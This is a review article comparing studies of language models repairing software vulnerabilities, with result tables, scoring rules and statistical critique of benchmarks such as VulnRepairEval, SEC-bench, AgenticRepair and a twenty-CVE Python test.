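In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) gave 14 models one attempt to repair each vulnerable Java function, without naming the flaw or its location. A patch succeeded if it compiled and passed the tests that trigger the vulnerability, which is a stricter check than a scanner. The set had 15 authentic vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones. Earlier work had created the artificial ones by using a model to alter the repaired code until the same tests failed in the same way. In one of them, the maintainers' check for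 unsafe paths is still there but examines the wrong variable.

The closest thing to a size comparison is between Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company with about 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active for each token. Two versions of Mistral 7B patched 8 of the 56 flaws each, and Mixtral patched 14. Across families, larger models did not consistently patch more flaws. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters also patched 14, while two Llama models with 70 billion patched 8 and 6. GPT-4o patched 7, and the smaller GPT-4o mini patched 6.

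Most of Mixtral's lead came from the artificial flaws, where it patched 7 and the two Mistrals patched 2 and 3. The larger model may have been better at unfamiliar problems, since any of the models could have memorized the public fixes for the authentic flaws. But the artificial flaws are not independent, because 17 of them are variants of just two originals, and no model patched any of the 17. Each model also had only one attempt per flaw, so an overall lead of six is only weak evidence that the larger model was better.

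Some failures had little to do with the models. For example, fixing one vulnerability also required a newer version of a library, which no model could supply by editing the single function it received. The models also overlapped much more in which vulnerabilities they patched than they had on ordinary bugs. Only two of the 56 vulnerabilities had a patch from just one model, so Garg and Degiovanni expect little benefit from combining these models.

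Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, reports that larger models repaired vulnerabilities more reliably than smaller ones. Rashidi asked seven open-weight models to fix 21 short programs in four languages, each with one well-known weakness, and collected 131 repairs. The models came from a pool with listed sizes of 22 billion to 675 billion parameters. To pass, a repair had to match a text pattern for the secure code and no longer match the pattern for the insecure code. Overall, 77% of repairs passed, and the rates for individual models ranged from 52% to 90%. In another 16%, the model removed the insecure code without adding the expected defense. Models did best when the fix was to swap one library call for another, and worst when they had to add a missing check.

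Some models attempted fewer programs than others because the hosting service throttled them more. The two models that attempted all 21 programs passed 71% and 52% of them, while the four models with the highest pass rates attempted between 14 and 20. Only three models attempted the hardest program, and none fixed it. Missing the difficult programs could therefore raise a model's pass rate by a few points, although that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The text patterns are also a weak check, because code can contain the right function but use it incorrectly.

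Rashidi also compared model sizes within a family, but the task was writing code from scratch. On a security scale from −1 to 1, Nemotron 3 scored 0.47 with 30 billion parameters and 0.62 with 550 billion. VulnRepairEval, a repair test that uses real exploits, includes Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters.

The table lists results for models of known size. B stands for billion parameters and M for million.

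| Study | Score | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Correct fixes to 483 bugs in Java projects | CodeLlama 7B: 74; Llama 2 13B: 37; StarCoder 15.5B: 86; DeepSeek-Coder 33B: 94 |
| Sun and colleagues | Correct fixes to 1,720 bugs in student and contest programs | CodeLlama 7B: 206; Llama 2 13B: 37; StarCoder 15.5B: 294; DeepSeek-Coder 33B: 508 |
| Kusama and colleagues | Python bugs fixed, out of 40 | GPT-Neo 125M: 2; 1.3B: 3; 2.7B: 6 |
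| Kusama and colleagues | Python bugs fixed, out of 40 | Llama 3.2 1B: 28; 3B: 35 |
| Kusama and colleagues | Bugs fixed with 8-bit weights, out of 40 | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B: 28; 1.5B: 34; 3B: 38; 7B: 39; 14B: 38 |
| Yan and colleagues | Flaw rate on SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks): before repair / after warning / after explanation | CodeLlama 7B: 9.8% / 9.1% / 7.3%; 34B: 6.0% / 6.0% / 5.2%. Llama 3.2 3B: 9.8% / 8.0% / 7.2%. Llama 3.1 8B: 11.2% / 9.2% / 7.6% |
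| Yan and colleagues | Same, on SecurityEval (121 tasks) | CodeLlama 7B: 19.0% / 16.5% / 16.5%; 34B: 9.9% / 7.4% / 6.6%. Llama 3.2 3B: 23.1% / 19.0% / 17.4%. Llama 3.1 8B: 24.0% / 19.0% / 15.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | Same, on CyberSecEval (321 tasks) | CodeLlama 7B: 12.8% / 10.3% / 9.0%; 34B: 17.8% / 15.9% / 16.2%. Llama 3.2 3B: 16.2% / 12.5% / 12.5%. Llama 3.1 8B: 17.1% / 11.2% / 14.6% |
| Garg and Degiovanni | Java flaws patched in one attempt, out of 56 (authentic + artificial) | Mistral 7B v0.2: 8 (6 + 2); Mistral 7B v0.3: 8 (5 + 3); DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 32B: 14 (6 + 8); Mixtral 8x7B: 14 (7 + 7); Llama 3.1 70B: 8 (5 + 3); Llama 3.3 70B: 6 (5 + 1) |

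### Finding the flaw

In one of these tests, the models received CodeQL warnings that identified the line to look at. Without such help, a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, and researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at finding flaws.

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Machine*, tested 14 models on 772 functions from C and C++ projects. Half were vulnerable, and the other half were the repaired versions of the same functions. The models had to say whether each function was vulnerable. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which gives 50% to a model that guesses or always gives the same answer:

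$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{vulnerable functions identified}}{\text{all vulnerable functions}} + \frac{\text{safe functions identified}}{\text{all safe functions}}\right)$$

Even with its best prompt, every model scored between 50% and 55%. On average, the models gave the same answer for both versions of a function in about 70% of pairs. The researchers compared ten models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder families, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and score (R² = 0.02, p = 0.72). Extra training on code made little difference to detection, though it had helped CodeLlama a great deal with repair.

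Other researchers have found a clear improvement with size once they gave the models enough context. Both results can hold, because a single function often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. For example, `add_bytes` is dangerous if a caller passes along whatever `count` the sender chose, and safe if every caller has already compared `count` with `len`. The function alone doesn't show which is true, however large the model is. When every model is close to guessing, their scores also differ very little with size. On the 40 one-line bugs, by contrast, the larger Qwen2.5-Coder models scored so close to perfect that extra parameters could add almost nothing.

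Missing context is probably not the whole explanation for the poor scores. Steenhoek and colleagues also tested the models on simple examples averaging 25 lines, and they scored only 42% to 67%. When the researchers read 300 of the models' explanations for the real functions, they found mistakes in half of those that discussed a bounds check or null check, even though the check was usually visible in the code. Larger models made such errors about as often as smaller ones.

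However, larger models followed the prompt better. CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters often analyzed an example from the prompt instead of the function in question. The 13-billion-parameter version did this less often, and the 34-billion-parameter version never did. This advantage may matter more when a prompt contains a lot of surrounding code, which could be another reason why a trend with size appears only when models get more context. The researchers chose their models in March 2024, before reasoning models were available, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

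## VulnRepairEval: twelve models against 23 real exploits

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that built Kumushi) tested twelve models on 23 vulnerabilities in Python software. Six were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and six answered directly. The twelve include Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, so the results allow comparisons by both size and reasoning. But 23 tasks are too few to distinguish any two of the models with confidence.

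### How the benchmark works

The researchers started with 449 CVEs in open-source Python projects and had 448 after cleaning up duplicate records of the fixes. To find exploits, they followed the reference links in the US government's vulnerability database to 2,493 web addresses. They used DeepSeek V3, which they later tested on the benchmark, to identify pages with complete, runnable exploit code. It flagged pages for 109 CVEs, and the researchers found only one false positive when they tried the code. The final benchmark has 23 CVEs from 2017 to 2024, covering nine types of vulnerability. The researchers don't explain why they dropped the other working exploits, so it is hard to know what kind of vulnerability the 23 represent.

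Each model received the path and full text of the source code that the maintainers changed in their fix, with an instruction to find and repair any errors or security flaws. The prompt didn't name the weakness, point to a line or include the PoC. The model had to reply with either a diff or a fixed phrase meaning the code needed no patch. A diff lists the lines to remove and add, with line numbers and some surrounding code to show where the changes go.

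VulnRepairEval scores a patch by running the same PoC in two containers, isolated copies of the project that differ only in the patch. The patch passes only if the PoC succeeds in the original copy and fails in the patched one.

Wang and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of the 23 vulnerabilities:

- **Repair success** is the share for which the PoC stopped working after the patch.
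- **Clean application** is the share for which the standard tool, `git apply`, accepted the diff exactly as written. If it refused, the researchers tried a more tolerant tool that can cope with slightly wrong line numbers, and a patch applied that way could still count as a repair.
- **Abstention** is the share for which the model said the code was safe or gave no patch.

None of these measures would catch a patch that stops the PoC by breaking the program. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated patches from various tools on 100 Python vulnerabilities. Of the 119 patches that stopped the exploit, 15 failed the projects' own tests and a manual review rejected another six. If the same proportion held in VulnRepairEval, three or four of its 20 successful repairs would be wrong.

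At least one of the 20 looks doubtful. The joblib library ran user-supplied text as code. The maintainers' fix parses the text and accepts only simple arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's patch screens the text for suspicious patterns but still runs it as code. Wang and colleagues describe this approach as weaker than the official fix, but the patch counted as a repair because the PoC failed against it.

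### Results

The table gives each result as a number out of 23. The intervals are calculated from the published counts, by a method explained below.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning | Fixed | 95% interval for fix rate | Applied cleanly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | Yes | 5 | 10–42% | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Yes | 4 | 7–37% | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | No | 3 | 5–32% | 1 | 20 |
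| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not published | Yes | 2 | 2–27% | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not published | No | 2 | 2–27% | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | Yes | 2 | 2–27% | 3 | 3 |
| o4-mini | Not published | Yes | 1 | 1–21% | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not published | No | 1 | 1–21% | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | No | 0 | 0–14% | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | Yes | 0 | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |
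| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | No | 0 | 0–14% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | No | 0 | 0–14% | 0 | 11 |

On average, the models fixed 7% of the 23 vulnerabilities, and 15 were not fixed by any model. Thirteen of the 20 successful repairs were for three very similar flaws, in which a program loaded a YAML settings file with a function that could also run code hidden in the file. Replacing that function with a safer one can be enough to fix such a flaw. Without these three flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 would tie with two repairs each, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B would have none.

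DeepSeek V3 found nothing to fix in 20 of the 23 cases, but all three of its patches worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a patch for every case, but only five worked, and a reviewer would have had to pick them out. Wang and colleagues warn that people may believe the code is safe when V3 reports nothing to fix. They suspect that V3's training penalized wrong or harmful code too heavily, though they did not test this. All the code in the benchmark was vulnerable, so abstaining was always a mistake. On a mixture of safe and vulnerable code, V3's tendency to abstain might save reviewers a lot of time, while a model that always writes a patch would produce many useless ones.

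### Did larger reasoning models do better?

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is "a clear trend" for larger models with stronger reasoning to do better, but the counts show only a slight one.

Parameter counts are public for six of the twelve models. Qwen3 8B fixed no vulnerabilities with or without reasoning, Qwen3 235B fixed none without it and two with it, and the two DeepSeek models fixed three and four. The totals rise with size, but the DeepSeek models belong to a different family. The two Qwen3 sizes also differ less in parameters used per token than in total parameters, because Qwen3 235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion for each token, less than three times as many as the 8B model. The only other size comparison within a generation is between two size tiers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro fixing five and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixing two.

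Some results go the other way. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed one vulnerability, while the newer and generally much more capable GPT-4o fixed none. DeepSeek V3, which does not use reasoning, fixed more vulnerabilities than four of the six models that do.

Part of the apparent advantage of reasoning comes from a combined score that the researchers devised to rank the models. If $s$ is repair success, $c$ is clean application and $v$ is abstention, the score is

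$$S_p = \frac{5\,s\ln(1+c)}{4\ln(1+c)+s}\,(1-0.5v)$$

DeepSeek R1 gets 0.152 on this score and V3 gets 0.052, a threefold difference, although R1 fixed four vulnerabilities and V3 fixed three. V3 also ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gets zero because its one successful patch did not apply cleanly. Wang and colleagues say they use the score only to order the leaderboard and base their conclusions on repair success, but they cite it when they argue that R1 significantly outperformed V3.

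### How much can 23 tasks show?

If a model fixes 5 of 23 vulnerabilities, its success rate on similar ones could be well above or below 22%. The usual error bar assumes that the measured rate follows a bell curve around the true rate, which works poorly for small tests. For a model that fixed nothing, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

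$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 5/23$ and $n = 23$, the interval is $0.258 \pm 0.161$, or about 10% to 42%. It is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 23 vulnerabilities as independent, but the three YAML flaws are nearly the same task.

The models all faced the same vulnerabilities, so a fairer comparison counts only those that one model fixed and the other didn't. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each of these were a coin toss. Qwen3 235B fixed two vulnerabilities only with reasoning and none only without it. Two tosses land on the same side half the time ($p = 0.5$), so this is no evidence of a difference. DeepSeek R1 fixed two that V3 missed, and V3 fixed one that R1 missed, which is even less informative.

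The largest gap in the table is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the models that fixed nothing. All five disagreements favor Gemini, which gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

This misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, so no two of the twelve models differ significantly. A test this small could easily miss a real difference. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), which tested newer models on 20 Python vulnerabilities, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between models from the same family would take roughly 700 tasks.

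Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, ran a test ten times larger, with 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. They gave each model the vulnerable function and a description of the flaw, and checked the patches with both exploits and functional tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best of the models prompted directly, repairing 52 vulnerabilities (23%, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 28%).

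The larger test shows no clear benefit from reasoning. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 made 38 repairs without it and 34 with it. DeepSeek V3 stopped the exploit with 53 patches, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so with 47. Functional tests then rejected 12 of V3's patches and three of R1's, which left R1 ahead by 44 repairs to 41. A benchmark that runs only the PoC, as VulnRepairEval does, could therefore miss an advantage of reasoning.

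### Why the patches failed

Wang and colleagues sorted the six reasoning models' 138 attempts by outcome. In 92 (67%), the model missed the vulnerable code even though it had the right file. In another 32 (23%), it found the flaw but wrote a bad patch. The other 14 succeeded.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a patch in every case but missed the vulnerability in 14 of them. The "missed" category also includes at least one flaw that a model identified but dismissed. DeepSeek R1 identified a text-matching pattern that an attacker could use to stall the program, because some inputs could take a very long time to process, but it rated the risk minimal and left the code unchanged.

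Many of the bad patches had formatting errors. The GPT models often wrote relevant changes in diffs that even the tolerant tool could not apply, and none of GPT-4o's patches applied cleanly. These errors matter if people want to apply patches automatically, but they are weak evidence of whether a model understands the vulnerability. An agent that edits files directly doesn't have to write line numbers. Patches that applied cleanly also often failed to repair the vulnerability. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most of these, 13, but only two repairs.

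With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B missed the flaw in 18 cases and Qwen3 235B in 13. Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the smaller model wasted a lot of text on wrong ideas, while the larger one was better at dropping them and trying something else. They suggest that size makes a model's reasoning more resilient. This is plausible and would explain why reasoning helped only the larger Qwen3. However, they did not count how often either model recovered from a wrong idea, and they compared only one pair of models.

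Security analysts also rated each vulnerability as easy, medium or hard. The six reasoning models made eight repairs to easy vulnerabilities, five to medium ones and one to a hard one, which DeepSeek R1 made. The paper doesn't give how many vulnerabilities were at each level, so success rates can't be calculated. The hard ones were mostly design flaws, such as errors in a protocol's logic, and fixing these may require changes to several parts of a program.

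### Hints and agents

Most failures came from missing the flaw, so Wang and colleagues told the models what type of vulnerability to look for. This slightly helped Qwen3 235B without reasoning and Qwen3 8B with reasoning, made no difference to DeepSeek R1, and made DeepSeek V3 worse. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped only Qwen3 8B with reasoning, and only a little. Giving the models an example of a correct patch did not significantly improve formatting or repairs.

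More detailed information can help much more. When Wei and colleagues removed the description of the flaw and an example of a similar repair from their prompts, each model they prompted directly made 12 to 23 fewer repairs. Removing the instructions to reason step by step changed the totals by at most five.

Wang and colleagues also ran eight of the models in SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for software work. Together they made 13 repairs, compared with 11 when prompted directly. By the paper's own figures, three models improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, although the paper says most improved.

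| Model | Fixed when prompted directly | Fixed in SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek V3 gained the most from the agent because it classified less of the code as safe, with its abstentions falling from 20 to six. It made six repairs, compared with five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best result from direct prompting. The agent also reversed the order of the two DeepSeek models, which further weakens the case that reasoning made the difference. But V3 often filtered out dangerous input instead of correcting the underlying logic, so some of its repairs may address only the symptoms.

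Agents made a much larger difference in Bui and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly repaired 4 of 100 vulnerabilities when prompted directly, and between 22 and 41 when run in three agents. Those agents could run the exploit test and the project's tests as they worked, and revise a patch that failed. Wei and colleagues got a similar gain without an agent by returning test results to the model for up to five rounds, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs from 52 to 122. Each study scored patches with the same tests it used for feedback, so some of the gain may come from fitting patches to those tests.

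Newer models have overtaken all twelve models in VulnRepairEval. Shen and colleagues scored 300 C and C++ tasks with the original PoC, and the Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them, although it was given the PoC and a crash report.

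## Large and small models inside the same agent

DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both repaired more vulnerabilities when researchers put them in an agent, so a small model in a good scaffold might match a large model in a poor one. Several studies from 2026 can be used to check this because they run models of different sizes in the same agent, or the same model in different agents.

### SEC-bench

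Much of this evidence comes from SEC-bench, a set of vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects. Lee, Zhang and colleagues built it largely with language models (*SEC-bench*, 2025). They started with 38,201 vulnerability records and kept 898 that had a usable bug report and a sanitizer report. A team of agents then tried to build each project, reproduce the flaw and assemble a working fix, usually from the maintainers' own changes. This worked for 200 CVEs in 29 projects, at an average cost of $0.87 each. The researchers inspected every task by hand and removed any patches that appeared in the bug reports, since an agent could have copied them. In December 2025, the project added 100 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, bringing the total to 300 (SEC-bench, *Can LLM Agents Solve Critical Security Challenges*, 2025).

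The selection may favor easier flaws. The agents failed most often at reproducing the flaw, and only 2 of 48 candidates from PHP, one of the largest projects, made it into the benchmark.

For each task, an agent receives a description of the flaw, the sanitizer report, a working PoC and the full code, which averages 482,000 lines. The call stack in the report often hints at which files to read. A patch passes if it applies, compiles and stops the sanitizer from reporting the flaw when the PoC runs. The benchmark runs no regression tests, so Patches A and B from the `add_bytes` example would both pass.

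Lee and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 80 of the 200 CVE tasks. The small model o3-mini fixed 31% in SWE-agent and 12.5% in OpenHands, a much larger difference than the gap of under three points between o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent. The results were noisy. Five runs of o3-mini in SWE-agent averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The best score on all 200 tasks was 34%, compared with the 97.3% that Shen and colleagues later recorded on SEC-bench, partly with memorized patches.

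### Three size tiers in two scaffolds

*AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, July 2026) reported results for three OpenAI models in two scaffolds. In the plain scaffold, a lightweight open-source framework called Smolagents, GPT-5.2 repaired 134 of the 300 tasks (44.7%), GPT-5-mini 101 (33.7%) and GPT-5-nano 34 (11.3%).

The other scaffold, AgenticRepair, divides the work among four agents. Three investigate in parallel. One traces how data moves through the code, one runs the PoC under a debugger, and one searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. Each has up to 20 steps and writes a short summary. The fourth agent reads the summaries, writes a patch, rebuilds the program and reruns the PoC. It has up to 75 steps to produce a working patch.

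A flaw in PHP shows what the summaries can add. PHP crashed because it freed the same piece of text twice. The debugger showed where the second free happened. The code showed that an object held a pointer to a function's name without owning that text, and the history showed that earlier fixes had left the ownership rules inconsistent. The agent's patch gave the object its own copy of the name, which repaired the cause instead of skipping the second free.

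The table gives the results on the 200 CVE tasks. The three scoring rules are explained below it.

| Scaffold | Model | Generous rule | Medium rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 45.0% |
| Smolagents | GPT-5-mini | Not reported | Not reported | 34.5% |
| Smolagents | GPT-5-nano | Not reported | Not reported | 11.5% |
| AgenticRepair | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
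| AgenticRepair | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| AgenticRepair | GPT-5-nano | 19.0% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| AgenticRepair, one agent doing everything | GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 55.0% | 30.5% |

GPT-5-mini made 100 repairs in AgenticRepair, while GPT-5.2 made 90 in the plain scaffold. A lead of ten could be chance, but AgenticRepair at least made up for the difference between the two models. It did not help GPT-5-nano, which made 23 repairs in the plain scaffold and 20 in AgenticRepair. One possible reason is that nano also had to write the summaries it worked from. Yan and colleagues saw a similar problem when Llama 3.1 followed its own repair advice and ended up with more flawed programs on one dataset.

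AgenticRepair helped the strongest model most, which widened the gap between models. GPT-5.2 led mini by 10.5 points in Smolagents and by 25 in AgenticRepair. Some of that lead may not be due to size, since GPT-5.2 is a later generation than mini and nano. Mini and nano share a generation, so they are the better comparison of size tiers. Mini led nano by 23 points in Smolagents and by 40 in AgenticRepair.

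It isn't clear which part of AgenticRepair improved its results. When Fu and colleagues removed any one of the three investigations, the system lost only one to four repairs. They take this to mean that the investigations complement each other, but the losses would also be small if the three were mostly redundant. Giving the whole job to one agent did far more harm, lowering GPT-5.2's score to 30.5%, below its score in plain Smolagents. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single agent struggles to reason over so much material at once.

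### How the scoring rule changes the gap

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means an error. Fu and colleagues' three rules differ in which exit code they accept when the patched program runs the PoC:

- **Generous:** any exit code, as long as the patch applies and compiles and the PoC causes no sanitizer error or timeout.
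- **Medium:** the same, but the exit code must match the value that the benchmark expects for that task.
- **Strict:** the same as generous, but the exit code must be 0.

The strict rule can reject a correct repair. A PoC is often a malformed file, and a program may correctly refuse it and report an error. Suppose a program built around `add_bytes` exits with code 1 whenever the function returns -1. Then the maintainers' fix and Patch C would both fail the strict rule. Patch B, which always returns 0, would pass.

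Fu and colleagues base their main results on the strict rule, which they consider the most conservative. GPT-5.2 leads mini by 25 points under that rule, by 12.5 under the medium rule, which is SEC-bench's default, and by 11.5 under the generous one. Nano is far behind under every rule. At least 35 of mini's patches and at least ten of GPT-5.2's made the program exit with the code the benchmark expected, but failed the strict rule only because that code was not 0. So about half of the gap under the strict rule depends on whether the program finishes normally when it reads a malicious input, which many correct repairs don't require. GPT-5.2's patches may still be better where the program should tolerate the input, but only functional tests could show that.

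Of GPT-5.2's 80 failures on the 300 tasks in AgenticRepair, 53 were diffs that Git could not apply, often because they were cut off or malformed. Eight of these were for Exiv2, an image-metadata library, where the failed patches changed a median of about 2,000 lines. Fu and colleagues suggest checking that a patch applies before submitting it. They also looked for memorized patches and found that none of the 298 submitted patches matched the human fix exactly. On average, about 12% of the changed lines overlapped. A model could still have remembered the idea behind a fix without copying its text.

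### Twenty recent Python vulnerabilities

A model's size tier made much less difference in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, which Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro published in May 2026. Its benchmark is called CVE-Bench, as are two older benchmarks. Wang, Liu and Xiao's *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested repair on a different and larger set of CVEs, while the other *CVE-Bench* tests whether agents can exploit web applications.

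Gatti Pinheiro chose 20 vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects, 16 of which became public after March 2026. Each model tried each vulnerability three times, with a different prompt each time:

- **Advisory:** the full public description of the flaw.
- **Diagnose:** what an attacker can do, but not where the flaw is.
- **Locate:** the file and function, with only a hint of what is wrong.

The agent could read, search and edit files and run the project's tests, but it had no command line. Gatti Pinheiro left it out so that agents could not look up the fix in the project's history or online. After at most 20 turns, the benchmark ran hidden security tests and the project's regression tests. Claude Sonnet had written the security tests from the advisory and the maintainers' fix, because many fixes came without tests. Each security test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired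 code.

Five of these tests rejected valid repairs that differed from the maintainers'. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points and left the ranking unchanged. The table gives the corrected results. The Laguna models come from Poolside, and M.1 is the larger of the two.

| Model | Advisory (of 20) | Diagnose (of 20) | Locate (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
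| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 (48%) |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 (32%) |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

To compare two models, Gatti Pinheiro used an approximate version of McNemar's test. If $b$ is the number of runs that only the first model solved and $c$ the number that only the second solved, it calculates

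$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

GPT-5.5 solved four more runs than mini and one more than nano. A lead of four could not have been significant, because even if mini had solved nothing that GPT-5.5 missed, the exact form of the test would give $p = 2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$.

Gatti Pinheiro reports significant differences between the two vendors, with all four pairings of GPT-5.5 or nano with a Laguna model below $p = 0.05$. Those values come from a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if the researcher predicted in advance which model would win. For example, GPT-5.5 beat Laguna M.1 by 16 to 5, which gives $\chi^2 = 4.76$ and a two-sided $p$ of 0.029, while the published value is 0.015. The two-sided values for the other pairings are 0.034, 0.055 and 0.081, so only the two leads over Laguna M.1 remain significant. Even these two $p$-values may be too low, because the 60 runs are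 three attempts at each of 20 flaws.

GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much per run as mini, and Gatti Pinheiro concludes that the cheaper OpenAI models are the rational choice. That may be right for this setup, but the test was too small to show that the models perform equally well. A simple 95% interval for the difference, treating the runs as independent, ranges from mini being 11 points better to GPT-5.5 being 24 points better. The 11.5-point gap that Fu and colleagues found would fall well within that interval.

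The limit of 20 turns probably also held GPT-5.5 back. It averaged 19.3 tool calls per run, while mini and nano averaged about 14, and it ended many runs without editing anything. One repair was a two-line check that a user's email address had been verified. GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, decided that the problem must be elsewhere, and spent the rest of its turns reading other files. In another run, it worked out that a parser needed limits on the number and size of headers, but it ran out of turns after adding the settings and before adding the code to enforce them. AgenticRepair's repair agent could take 75 steps and used 28 on average. A larger limit might have let GPT-5.5 finish more repairs, though it might also have spent the extra turns searching.

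The smaller models were quicker to edit but less careful. Nano broke existing behavior in eight of its 60 runs, mini in four and GPT-5.5 in two. In a run on the JupyterHub notebook server, mini found the right file, which exempted some requests from a security check, but it removed the wrong exemption and left the exploitable one in place. Every regression test passed, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

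### What access to execution adds

Gatti Pinheiro's agents could run the projects' own tests but not the hidden security tests, while the agents in Bui and colleagues' Vul4Py benchmark could run both kinds. Vul4Py has 100 vulnerabilities from 60 projects, with a developer's test for each vulnerability. Bui and colleagues gave every system the CVE identifier and the lines the human fix had changed, so finding the flaw was not the main obstacle.

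| System | Model | Correct repairs (of 100) | Average cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | GPT-4o | 0 | $0.03 |
| Direct prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | $0.05 |
| APPATCH | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | $0.05 |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | $1.43 |
| Trae Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | $7.52 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | $1.32 |

APPATCH, a specialized repair tool, gives the model selected context about the flaw but does not run the code. Bui and colleagues had to adapt it from C to Python, which may partly explain its low score. They conclude that running tests and revising the patch matter more than a better prompt.

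That is probably right, although the agents also had access to the rest of the project and could take up to 100 steps. All three agents could execute code, but OpenHands made nearly twice as many correct repairs as SWE-agent, so the rest of the scaffold matters too. The study provides less evidence about the choice of model, because all three agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Direct prompting cost less per correct repair, about $1.25 compared with $3.20 for OpenHands, but it repaired only 4 of the 100 vulnerabilities.

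*Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 55 C and C++ vulnerabilities, first alone and then inside the paper's agent, KeaRepair, which analyzes the code, looks up similar past fixes and retries up to five times when a patch fails. The models fixed between 24 and 30 of the flaws alone, even though the prompt told them where the human patch had been made, and between 40 and 46 inside the agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest model in the agent, but its 40 repairs, at an average cost of $0.09 per flaw, still beat the best model working alone. The ranking also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first alone and third in the agent.

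### Smaller models in stronger agents

AgenticRepair did not help the smallest model, but EviRepair, another multi-agent system, did. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in that system and in two general-purpose scaffolds, Codex and OpenCode, on SEC-bench, scored by the medium rule, and on the 230 tasks in PatchEval.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-27B |
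|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Codex | 73.0% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| SEC-bench | OpenCode | 90.0% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| SEC-bench | EviRepair | 96.3% | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| PatchEval | Codex | 78.3% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
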